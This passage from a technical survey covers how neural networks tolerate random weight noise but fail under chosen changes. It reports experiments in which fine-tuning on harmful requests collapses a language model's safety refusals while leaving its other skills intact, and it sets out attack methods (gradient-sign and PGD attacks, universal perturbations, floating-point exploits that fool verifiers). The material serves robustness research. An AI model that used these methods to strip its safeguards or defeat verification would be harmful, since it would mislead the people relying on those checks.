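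Analogue hardware is close to what the connectionists had in mind, because an analogue weight has no single bit that can change its value greatly, and its errors are mostly small and spread out. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes noisy training as a common countermeasure on analogue chips and extends it to noise that varies during use, for example with temperature.

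Retraining all the weights of a large language model takes a lot of computation. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) instead leave the original weights fixed on the analogue arrays and train a small set of additional weights to compensate for the hardware's errors. They report consistently lower loss on new text for Llama models with about one billion and eight billion weights, across several noise settings.

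The way a model generates text also affects its tolerance. Most language models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token after another and cannot change a token once it is written. A diffusion language model fills in a whole passage over several rounds. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) compared the two using measurements on a cluster of 16 analogue chips and found that diffusion models withstood between 1.4 and 3 times as much weight noise. The paper attributes this advantage to diffusion models making the all-or-nothing choice of each token later, when more of the context is settled, so that an early wrong token has less opportunity to cause errors in the rest of the text. It rejects the explanation that errors average out over the rounds.

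### Basins in large language models

The most detailed evidence on language models comes from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They took the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with eight billion weights, and added a different random number to each weight. They drew these numbers from a normal distribution and multiplied them by a noise scale α, which they increased step by step. They tested the altered models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and AdvBench (harmful requests that a model should refuse).

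Each score stayed nearly flat up to some amount of noise and then collapsed, a shape that Chen and colleagues call a basin. For Qwen2.5-7B the safety score kept its maximum value of 1 up to a noise scale of 0.001, and the mathematics and MMLU scores held at 0.84 and 0.76 up to 0.0015. The coding score fell as follows:

| Noise scale | 0 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
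| Share of programs correct | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0 |

The first 0.004 of noise cost 14 percentage points. The next 0.002 cost the remaining 74.

The basin was wider in larger models. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion weights, had a smooth curve with hardly any flat region, while the 32-billion-weight model's basin was almost twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. Averaging over more terms could produce this trend, but Chen and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They suggest that large networks have so many equivalent settings of their weights that the settings lie close together. Basins also tended to be wider for easier tasks, and three models that handle both images and text behaved similarly.

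Different random directions gave nearly identical curves. The team tested Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench and claimed, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of all directions keep the safety score at its best value at a noise scale of 0.01, and over 65% do at 0.02. These figures are hard to reconcile with the run that used raw scores, where the same model's safety score stayed at its maximum only up to 0.001 and its coding score was zero by 0.006. The paper also gives the width of the safety basin as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. The shape of the curves, which recurs across models and tasks, is better supported than any particular width.

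A task score can stay the same even when noise changes many tokens, provided that the new tokens lead to an equally acceptable answer. Chen and colleagues asked noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, using greedy decoding so that only the weights could change the output. The wording differed from copy to copy, but every copy refused. The flat region therefore cannot be explained entirely by small noise staying within the margin and leaving the model's choice of tokens unchanged.

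It is less clear whether longer training widens the basin. Chen and colleagues found that it did in a small GPT-2 model they trained themselves. But they cite a concurrent paper by Springer and colleagues (2025) which suggests that language models trained for very long become less robust to random changes in their weights. Jacobson and colleagues saw something similar in their image classifier. During ordinary training, its accuracy without noise kept rising, while its accuracy under noise peaked early and then declined.

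### The edge on a continuous measure

The collapse looks gradual when measured by likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the correct text. Peng and colleagues (2024) had reported that language models degrade gradually under weight noise. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of measure, since their own likelihood curve for Qwen2.5-7B is also smooth, with no sudden drop. This fits the argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that all-or-nothing scoring can make a smooth change look sudden.

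Performance can degrade smoothly but still rapidly, however. Chen and colleagues report GPT-2's loss on ordinary web text at each noise scale. Converted to perplexity, it rises from 21 without noise to 23 at a scale of 0.01, 40 at 0.02, 437 at 0.03 and about 1,650 at 0.035. (Pure guessing would give about 50,000, the size of the vocabulary.) When the noise scale doubles from 0.005 to 0.01, the increase in loss over the noiseless model roughly quadruples, as the curvature formula predicts. When the scale doubles again to 0.02, the increase grows eightfold, so the formula underestimates the damage well before the model becomes useless.

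Training with noise moves this steep part to much larger noise scales. The team trained a second copy of the model with random noise of 0.01 on its weights. When tested without noise, this copy had a slightly worse perplexity than the original, at 22, but with noise at a scale of 0.035 its perplexity was still only 34. In a longer run, the gap between the two models without noise shrank to about half a point.

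### The worst direction

All these results concern random directions. Chen and colleagues also searched for the direction that harms a model most. They repeatedly adjusted the change to the weights to increase the damage, keeping the change's Euclidean length equal to that of the random noise. For all three models and all four tests, performance was already at its worst at the smallest step they plotted, so the flat region does not extend in that direction. Because there are no measurements closer in, the experiment cannot show whether performance drops at once or declines over a very short distance.

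A theorem that they borrow from work on adversarial examples shows how little a wide basin guarantees. Suppose that a model has an average score of p, between 0 and 1, under random noise of scale σ. If one then moves its weights by a distance r in any direction at all, the average score under noise is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of length 0.003 leaves a guaranteed score of 0.61, and a move of length 0.01 leaves only 0.02. Random noise of scale 0.003 on seven billion weights has a length of about 251. The guarantee has thus practically run out at 1/25,000 of the distance that the model tolerates in a typical direction.

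Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) moves a model's weights in directions that are neither random nor the worst possible. When the new examples resembled the original training data, Chen and colleagues found a basin much like the random one. When they fine-tuned on harmful requests, the safety score collapsed quickly as the weights moved in the resulting direction, while scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. A direction from training on code with hidden security flaws also had a narrower basin for safety but not for general knowledge. Moving the weights in a chosen direction can therefore lower some scores and leave others intact, which random noise on all the weights is unlikely to do.

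Moving the weights in a chosen direction can also be safer than moving them in a random one. One of DeepSeek's fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B still works at a distance of 359 from the original, beyond the 251 that Chen and colleagues give as the basin's radius. Distance from the trained weights is therefore a poor predictor of damage unless the direction is also known.

### Whether a flat region with an edge is graceful

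The image classifier of Jacobson and colleagues degrades gracefully throughout the range they tested, but "tolerant up to a limit" describes the language models here better than "graceful". Qwen2.5-7B's coding score falls from 0.74 to 0.11 when the noise rises by 38%, from 0.004 to 0.0055. The ordinary GPT-2 model does not clearly degrade gracefully either, since its perplexity grows elevenfold when the noise rises by half, from 0.02 to 0.03.

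A gradual decline warns anyone relying on the model, because the score drops visibly long before the model is useless. A flat region gives no such warning, because the score looks the same near the edge as in the middle. An engineer who knows that the noise will stay well inside the basin should prefer the flat region, since performance does not drop there. One who does not know the noise level would be better off watching perplexity or the margins, which start to change earlier.

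The edge also differs from the abrupt failure that Dijkstra's argument predicts, where the amount of damage a network survives varies randomly from copy to copy. When noise is added to every weight, copies reach the edge at about the same noise scale, because nearly all random directions give the same curve. An experiment could therefore distinguish the two kinds of failure by damaging many copies of one language model and recording when each fails, even if both kinds look equally sudden in any single copy.

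## The argument that networks are fragile to chosen changes

Chen and colleagues found that language models tolerate a lot of random noise on their weights but hardly any change in the worst direction. Researchers had noticed the same contrast more than ten years earlier when changing the inputs of image classifiers. Many came to think that a network withstands almost any small random change to its input, but that almost every input also has some tiny change that would make the network fail.

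### The discovery

A faint change to a photograph does not alter what it shows, so Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, expected a good classifier to give the same answer before and after. To check, they searched for the smallest change r that makes a network give image x a chosen wrong label l. An exact search is too hard, so they used a standard optimiser to minimise

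c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network comes to favour the wrong label. They adjusted the constant c to find a small change that still succeeded.

The search worked for every image they tried on every network they studied. They altered pictures so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them all as ostriches. The root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

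Random noise did far less harm than chosen changes. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a chosen change of size 0.063 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, about 16 times as large, made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them still got the right label.

The changes also caused errors in networks they were not designed for. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained separate networks on each half. They enlarged the changes designed for one network to a size of 0.1 and tested them on the others. A network of a different size trained on the same half misclassified 98% of the altered images, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size caused error rates below 3%.

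"Intriguing properties of neural networks" described the function a network computes as "fairly discontinuous", though strictly it is continuous but steep. The paper also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight main layers can magnify a change. These limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product, about 790,000, is an upper limit for the eight layers together. The paper noted that a large limit does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough one would rule them out.

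### How many tiny changes add up

One early suspicion was that deep networks are fragile because they are extremely nonlinear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they are fragile because they are too close to linear. Their argument starts from a single weighted sum of n inputs,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose that an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most effective choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. Each term then grows by ε|wᵢ|, so the sum grows by

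ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If the signs of the changes are random instead, the shifts mostly cancel, as independent errors do, and their sum has a typical size of only

ε √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

which is ε times the Euclidean length of the weights. If all the weights have the same size m, the chosen change shifts the sum by εmn and the random one by about εm√n. The chosen change is therefore √n times as effective.

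For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this factor is 388, the same as for Euclidean length. If each weight has size 0.01 and each input changes by one brightness level, the chosen change shifts the sum by 5.9 and the random change shifts it by about 0.015. Nobody would see either change, but a shift of 5.9 in a logit can easily be larger than the margin.

The factor is smaller when the weights are unequal. If they follow a normal distribution, it is about 310 for the same image. If one weight is far larger than all the others combined, it is close to 1, because the only choice that matters is the sign of the change to that weight's input. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, obtained the square-root rule for linear classifiers assuming random weights, which makes such extreme imbalance unlikely.

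A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but it behaves much like one near any given input. The gradient then takes the place of the weights. It lists how fast the loss rises as each input number increases, and a computer can calculate it at about the cost of one training step. This gives a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

Goodfellow and colleagues used it on GoogLeNet, another image classifier, with ε = 0.007. This is the smallest step of an 8-bit image on the scale this network uses. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces their best-known example, a photograph of a panda that the network labelled as a gibbon after the change.

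For a purely linear classifier, the one-step attack is exactly the worst case. A linear model that distinguished threes from sevens on MNIST with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate when each pixel could change by up to 0.25. With the same limit, a deeper network got 89.4% wrong, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%. The success of such a crude method supports the linear account but doesn't show that linearity is the only cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where even a rare set of errors can lie close to many points.

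Averaging protects a network against independent errors but helps little against changes chosen by an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks from different random starting points and averaged their answers. The group got 91.1% of the images wrong when the attack targeted the whole group, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member. Training a single network on images with random noise of the same size as the attack also helped little. Two versions of this training gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% under attack, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network. Random noise has an average effect of zero along any particular direction, so training on it rarely exposes the network to a difficult case.

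### Why random tests miss the damage

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured the contrast between chosen and random changes most directly, in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They looked for a small adversarial change to each image and measured its Euclidean length. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each image where the attack succeeded, with lengths up to five or ten times that of the adversarial change. They counted an image as flipped if any of the 2,000 changed its label.

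| Test images | Numbers per image (n) | √n | Vulnerable to a chosen change | Of these, flipped by random changes up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 28 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 52 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 55 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 150,528 | 388 | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
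| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 150,528 | 388 | 97.1% | not measured | 1.4% |

The first three rows are medians over two-class networks, while the ImageNet networks had 1,000 classes. The comparison between small and large images is therefore not perfectly controlled, but the difference is in the direction the square-root rule implies.

However, the rule doesn't fit the small images very well. If the boundary between classes were flat, a random change ten times as long as the shortest attack would cross it on a CIFAR-10 image about once in 66 million tries. With 2,000 tries per image, about one image in 33,000 would flip, but the team found that 40.6% did. Either the boundaries curve towards the images, or the attack often missed the shortest route. Random noise therefore flips small images more often than it would with a flat boundary, though the noise still has to be much larger than the attack.

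Sutton and colleagues proved that, near a flat boundary, random noise whose length is a fixed multiple of the attack's becomes exponentially less likely to reveal the weakness as n grows. They also constructed a case in which typical inputs get so close to the boundary as n grows that random changes do reveal the weakness. A modest distance from the boundary is therefore enough for random tests to miss it.

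A version of Parnas's worry about testing applies to neural networks, even though the functions they compute are continuous. A network can pass 2,000 random tests around an image and still fail on an input a tenth as far from the image.

An attacker doesn't need to find the worst direction exactly. Under Fawzi and colleagues' √(d/m) rule, an attacker who can use only a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change ten times as long as the smallest one that works in any direction. When they tested the rule on VGG-19, the necessary change was on average 4% longer than that. They also built a change entirely out of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", repeated at different positions and sizes. The words were too faint to see, but the network labelled the picture as a pineapple.

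*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single faint pattern can change a network's answer on most natural images, and that the same pattern works well on other networks. An attacker can therefore prepare the pattern before seeing the image.

The damage also appears to come from only a few directions. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, used a network's weights and active units to calculate a small set of directions in which its output should be most sensitive. Their attack on an MNIST classifier succeeded on 28.0% of images. When they removed the part of each adversarial change that lay in these directions, the success rate fell to 9.2%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 25.4%. They tested this only on MNIST, so it is unclear whether so few directions matter in larger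 images.

### Networks that do more than choose a label

The outputs in these examples change abruptly partly because the final step chooses a label, as in greedy decoding. But a network that returns a number can also be too sensitive. Johnson and Rim cite earlier work on a network that predicts tsunami waves from geodetic measurements. In that work, a change counted as adversarial if altering the measurements by 0.5% changed the predicted surface height by 30%, a sixtyfold amplification that makes no sense for a stable physical process. Such changes did exist, and they lay largely in the kind of sensitive directions just described.

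Models that accept both images and text are also vulnerable, because an attacker can slightly adjust the numbers that represent an image. In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein altered the captions written by OpenFlamingo, an open image-and-text model, by making changes to the images that were too faint to see. This shows that the weakness is not limited to classifiers, but a result from one early model is weak evidence of how vulnerable current models are. An attacker has less freedom with text, because a word cannot be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel value can.

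### How researchers measure robustness

The usual test fixes a size limit and looks for the most damaging change within it. The one-step attack is a weak way to search. As Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), its inventors designed it to be fast, and many smaller steps do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the limit and repeats

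xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at xₜ)).

Here α is the step size, and if a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, Π moves it back to that limit. The gradient can change as the pixels change, so the attack recomputes it at each step. Testers often run the attack from several starting points and count the image as a failure if any run succeeds.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) measured it for three copies of a small network that recognises items of clothing. One had ordinary training, and the other two also trained on adversarial images. The attack used 20 steps from each of three starting points, and pixel values ranged from 0 to 1.

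| Training | No attack | Attack with ε = 0.1 | Attack with ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| On attacks with ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| On attacks with ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two specially trained networks have almost the same robust accuracy at a size limit of 0.1 but differ by 60 percentage points at 0.2. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without its size limit, and a good figure at one limit doesn't show that the network will stay accurate at a slightly larger one.

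Durgule also argues that the loss during an attack is a poor sign of robustness, because these two networks had similar loss curves. The evidence is weak, since the curves came from attacks at 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies were also similar. Their accuracies differed greatly only at 0.2.

An image that survives a tester's attacks may still be vulnerable to another attack, so the reported robust accuracy is always at least as high as the true figure. Overestimates of this kind have repeatedly misled the field. According to Johnson and Rim, a survey by Athalye and colleagues (2018) of the defences presented at a single conference found that most relied on hiding the gradient, and that attackers who knew this could get around them.

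Rounding is a simple way to hide a gradient. Suppose that a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels before the network sees it. A slight change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. But the damaging images still exist, and an attacker can find them by calculating the gradient as if the rounding step were absent, or by designing the change on another network and relying on it to work on this one too. Testers now often use AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. Durgule reports that when AutoAttack's inventors applied it to published defences, many did much worse than before.

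The standard attack, PGD, can fail even when the gradient is accurate. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, point out that PGD usually minimizes the probability of the right label, but an attack succeeds only if some wrong label becomes more likely than the right one. In one of their examples, PGD reduced the probability of the right label to 30% but failed because the most likely wrong label had only 20%. Another change to the same image left the right label at 35% but succeeded because it raised one wrong label to 57%. The attacker should therefore reduce the margin between the right label and the most likely wrong one.

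Liu and colleagues designed an attack that first lowers the right label's probability and then concentrates the remaining probability on a single wrong label. They tested it on networks trained to resist attacks, limiting the change to each pixel to 8/255. On CIFAR-10 with one common network design, PGD succeeded on an average of 49.3% of images and the new attack on 54.3%. Most of this gain was already available from an attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2016, which reached 52.5%.

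The error was also larger for some defences than for others. A training method called MART reduced the attack's success by 8.1 percentage points compared with standard adversarial training when tested with PGD, but by only 4.4 points when tested with the new attack. A weak test can therefore exaggerate one defence's advantage over another when part of the difference is in how well each resists that particular test.

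Liu and colleagues also varied the limit on the size of the change when attacking a network with standard adversarial training. The new attack succeeded on 33% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, 59% at 8/255, 80% at 12/255, 93% at 16/255 and 99.5% at 24/255. The success rate rises gradually because the images lie at different distances from the boundary, as the 500 questions did in Wu and Xu's test.

### Guarantees, and what rounding does to them

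Randomised smoothing proves that no change below a certain length can alter the label, which attack-based tests cannot do. It runs the network on many copies of an image, each with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the most common label.

The guarantee comes from the same theorem that Chen and colleagues applied to weights. If the most common label wins with probability p, the theorem implies that it still wins more than half the time after any change whose Euclidean length is less than

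R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise has a length of about 194, so the network has to handle noise 167 times as long as the largest change the guarantee covers. An attacker who spreads a change of length 1.16 evenly over the image alters each number by about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level.

A tester has to estimate p by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits R to 3.8σ. The guarantee also applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so the original network, run once on the clean image, may still fail.

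Sutton and colleagues object that, in high dimensions, methods based on random noise may need exponentially many samples to find a single failure. That is true if the noise is only a few times as long as the attack. Smoothing can use much longer noise, which crosses the boundary often enough to measure. For a linear classifier, for example, R is exactly the distance to the boundary. Their other finding is a more serious problem for smoothing, which needs a network that recognises very noisy images. When they trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with large random noise, accuracy fell sharply and vulnerability to attack hardly changed.

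Other methods prove directly that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a limit, by calculating how high or low each unit's value can go. Many of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs on hardware that rounds.

A guarantee proved in exact arithmetic can fail when the network runs in floating point. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to a value, subtracts the same number, and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. If the value is 1, the exact result is 1, so the proof would guarantee a "yes". But FP32 cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216, so the computed result is 0 and the network outputs "no".

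Ordinary networks seldom contain anything so extreme, but an attacker can look for inputs whose margin is close to zero, where a small rounding error is enough to change the network's answer. Jia and Rinard did this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), finding inputs that disproved a verifier's claims about a trained network. They also constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong results.

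The remedy, which follows from Wu and Xu's lemma about greedy decoding, is to prove that the margin stays above twice the largest rounding error in any logit, not just above zero. In FP32 this usually raises the required margin only a little. In BF16 it could raise it more, since the average error of 0.26 that Wu and Xu measured would require a margin of about 0.5. Smoothing has a similar gap, because its formula assumes exactly normal noise and a computer can only draw from a finite set of numbers.

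### Whether the size limits make sense

Johnson and Rim object that researchers justified studying adversarial examples by saying that people cannot see the changes, but that the usual limits on these changes have since grown well past the point where people start to see them. For example, the limits of 0.1 and 0.2 in Durgule's tests allow each pixel to change by up to 26 or 51 brightness levels.

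A related objection is that a real attacker has no reason to keep the change small. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, rotate it, cover part of it or send a different picture. A network that resists every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail against all of these.

The best reply is that the limit makes it possible to tell when the network is wrong. If a change is too small to alter the right answer, any new answer is an error, and nobody has to judge each altered image separately. The change can still be visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended their limit of 0.25 on MNIST by noting that each pixel is basically either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily. A limit this large would be harder to defend for photographs in which faint details matter.

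The reply also applies in part to security. An attacker who may do anything can make small changes, so a network must withstand them to be secure. Withstanding them isn't enough, though, because the attacker can also make other kinds of changes.

The objection to visible changes applies mainly to tests of specially trained networks, because ordinary networks fail under changes that nobody can see. The ostrich images changed by less than two brightness levels per pixel on average, so they alone show that a very small change to an input can have a large effect.

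## Why adversarial examples exist and how far training removes them

Better training can do little about adversarial examples if every function with as many inputs as an image classifier is fragile to chosen changes, but other ways of training might remove most of the fragility if it comes from what present networks learn. The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues doesn't settle which is true, because training sets the weights, and some choices of weights make a network far more sensitive than others. Later explanations differ on how much of the fragility is avoidable.

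### Geometry in many dimensions

Some researchers argue that adversarial examples follow from the number of dimensions alone. In a space of many dimensions, nearly all points lie close to the edge of any region that is not extremely small. Suppose that an input consists of d numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and that a classifier gets a share q of such inputs wrong. Whatever the shape of the region where it errs, the share of inputs within a distance r of an error is at least

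Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r),

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If q is 1%, half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error and 99% lie within 4.65. With 150,528 numbers, a typical input has a length of 388, so a move of 1.2% of its length is enough to reach an error from almost anywhere. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises that figure only to 1.8%.

The weak point is the assumption that inputs resemble random noise, which photographs do not. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the real images of one class vary mainly in about 10 to 20 directions. In 20 dimensions, a normally distributed input has a length of only about 4.5, so a move of 4.65 is no longer small. The calculation also does not cover images outside the set of natural ones, which an attacker is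 free to use.

Other proofs fix the input and draw the network's weights at random. The early ones covered fully connected networks, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. But most image classifiers have been convolutional, applying the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a nearly optimal result for these networks in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

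Their theorem concerns a network that chooses between two classes by the sign of its output. Its weights are drawn from normal distributions, as is common before training starts, and its input can be any n numbers between −1 and 1. With a probability of at least 95%, a single step along the gradient reverses the network's choice, and the length of that step does not grow with n. The input's length grows roughly as √n unless most of its numbers are near zero, so the step is about 1/√n of the input's length, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. A linear classifier with random weights already needs a change of this order, so no general result could guarantee that a much shorter step is enough.

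The outline of the proof is short. With high probability, three things hold for a random network:

1. The output at the original input is at most a in size.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least C.
3. The gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C.

The gradient's length then stays at least 2C/3 along the way, so moving a distance of 2a/C shifts the output by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output's sign flips. Neither a nor C depends on the size of the image.

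The proof applies only to networks with a fixed number of layers, which may not widen much from one to the next. It also requires a smooth activation function (the nonlinear step in each layer), which rules out ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result holds for ReLU too. Finally, the number of values at each position, even in the input, must grow with the logarithm of the number of positions, whereas a colour photograph has three values per pixel whatever its size.

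The larger doubt is whether a result about random weights applies to trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so neither of its answers is meaningfully wrong. The 95% applies to randomly drawn weights, which trained weights are not. Training could push the output for real images far from zero, which raises a, or flatten the function around them, which lowers C. In either case the attacker needs a longer step. The theorem still makes the fragility of ordinary networks less puzzling. They start out fragile, and ordinary training measures its loss only on unaltered images, so it does not directly optimize for robustness.

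### Faint patterns that predict the class

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the training photographs that predict the class but are too faint or too strange for people to notice. Ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the class, so a network learns these patterns along with the visible ones. An attacker can then make the network classify a picture of a dog as a cat by adding the faint pattern of a cat to it.

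"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the small changes that fool a network contain patterns that help classify ordinary images. For each training image in CIFAR-10, a class was picked at random and the image was changed slightly so that a trained network gave that class. The altered image was then labelled with the new class, so a picture that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained from scratch on only these images gave the true label for about 63% of unaltered test photographs, compared with about 95% for a network trained in the usual way and 10% for guessing.

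A harsher version of the experiment replaced each class label with a fixed other one, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. A network that learned from what the pictures visibly show would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero, but the new network still got about 44% right. The small changes to the pictures must therefore have carried information about the real classes. This would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since two networks that learn from similar photographs can pick up the same faint patterns.

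Several researchers replied in the journal *Distill* the same year. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that did not transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about real images. Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial examples are simply bugs. Eric Wallace trained a network only on unaltered images that another network had got wrong, using that network's wrong answers as labels, and it still did much better than chance on real images. On this view, the original experiment is one case of a network's answers, right or wrong, passing on what it has learned to another network. Gabriel Goh found that some visible information leaked into the labels in the random version of the experiment, but not in the harsher version.

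The replies narrow the claim without overturning it. Nakkiran's result shows that an attack can work without useful patterns. Wallace's makes the experiment less surprising, but the second network still had to learn something from the altered images that applied to real ones. Salvatore and colleagues raise a different objection. Their measurements suggest that robust networks differ from ordinary ones over the whole space of images, not just in ignoring certain patterns, and they argue that the account does not explain why.

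### The region that a network assigns to a concept

Salvatore and colleagues measured how varied the images are that a network confidently puts in one class. For the class "cat", they consider every possible image to which the network gives a probability above 90% of being a cat, including images that look like nothing at all. They sample this region by starting from random pixels and following the gradient until the probability passes 90%. They then compute

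(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their main directions. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the result is k.

| Network | Robust accuracy | Dimension of a class region | Numbers per image | Dimension of real images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 0% | about 3,060 | 3,072 | about 10 |
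| Early robust network, CIFAR-10 | 43% | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | above 70% | about 250 | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0% | over 130,000 | 150,528 | about 20 |

The team calls this gap "exponential misalignment", because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. A cube with sides of length 2 has a volume of about a million in 20 dimensions and about 10^921 in 3,060. The gap also appears in CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Its regions for "a photo of a bedroom" had more than 135,000 dimensions, and those for a string of random letters had about the same number.

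One explanation of adversarial examples is that the region of images a network classifies as cats extends in nearly every direction, so every image is close to some part of it. An ellipsoid placed at random in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images illustrates this. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 on average to its squared distance from a random image. That squared distance is about 500 if the ellipsoid extends in only a few dimensions, and falls to about 50 if it extends in all of them. But an attacker who changes every number in an image by 8/255 moves it a squared distance of only 3. The ellipsoid therefore shows why a region that extends in more directions is closer to a random image, but not why such small changes work.

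Measurements on real networks were closer to the prediction. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension. The squared distance from a random image to the region rose from near zero in the least robust networks to about 600 in those with the lowest-dimensional regions. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same order. Most images sampled from the regions looked like noise to a person. A few from the most robust networks, sampled from regions with only 80 to 140 dimensions, resembled a horse, a dog or a deer.

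These numbers have three limitations. A region's dimension doesn't measure its volume, since a tiny ball in 3,072 dimensions has the same dimension as the whole space. No two classes can both have a probability above 90% for the same image, so the ten regions don't overlap and on average each fills at most a tenth of the space. The sampling also starts from random pixels, which vary equally in all 3,072 directions. If a short move is enough to reach the region, the samples keep nearly all of that variation, and the high dimension mostly reflects the short distance. The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach. They give the correct class a probability of only 60 to 70% even on real test images they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks often give it 95% or more.

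The correlation also doesn't show whether a lower dimension makes networks more robust or robustness lowers the dimension, because none of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension. The measurements do show that an ordinary network will confidently assign almost any noise to any class after a slight adjustment, and that robust networks do so less readily.

### Features that overlap inside the network

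A further explanation starts from a shortage of room. The last layers of ResNet-18 describe an image with 512 numbers, from which the network reads scores for 1,000 classes. It cannot give each class a direction of its own at right angles to all the others, so some directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, reading off feature j gives

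aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. In normal use most features are absent and the sum is small. An attacker can switch on many of them slightly. A hundred features that each overlap with the target by 0.1 and each gain a strength of 0.05 together raise the reading by 0.5.

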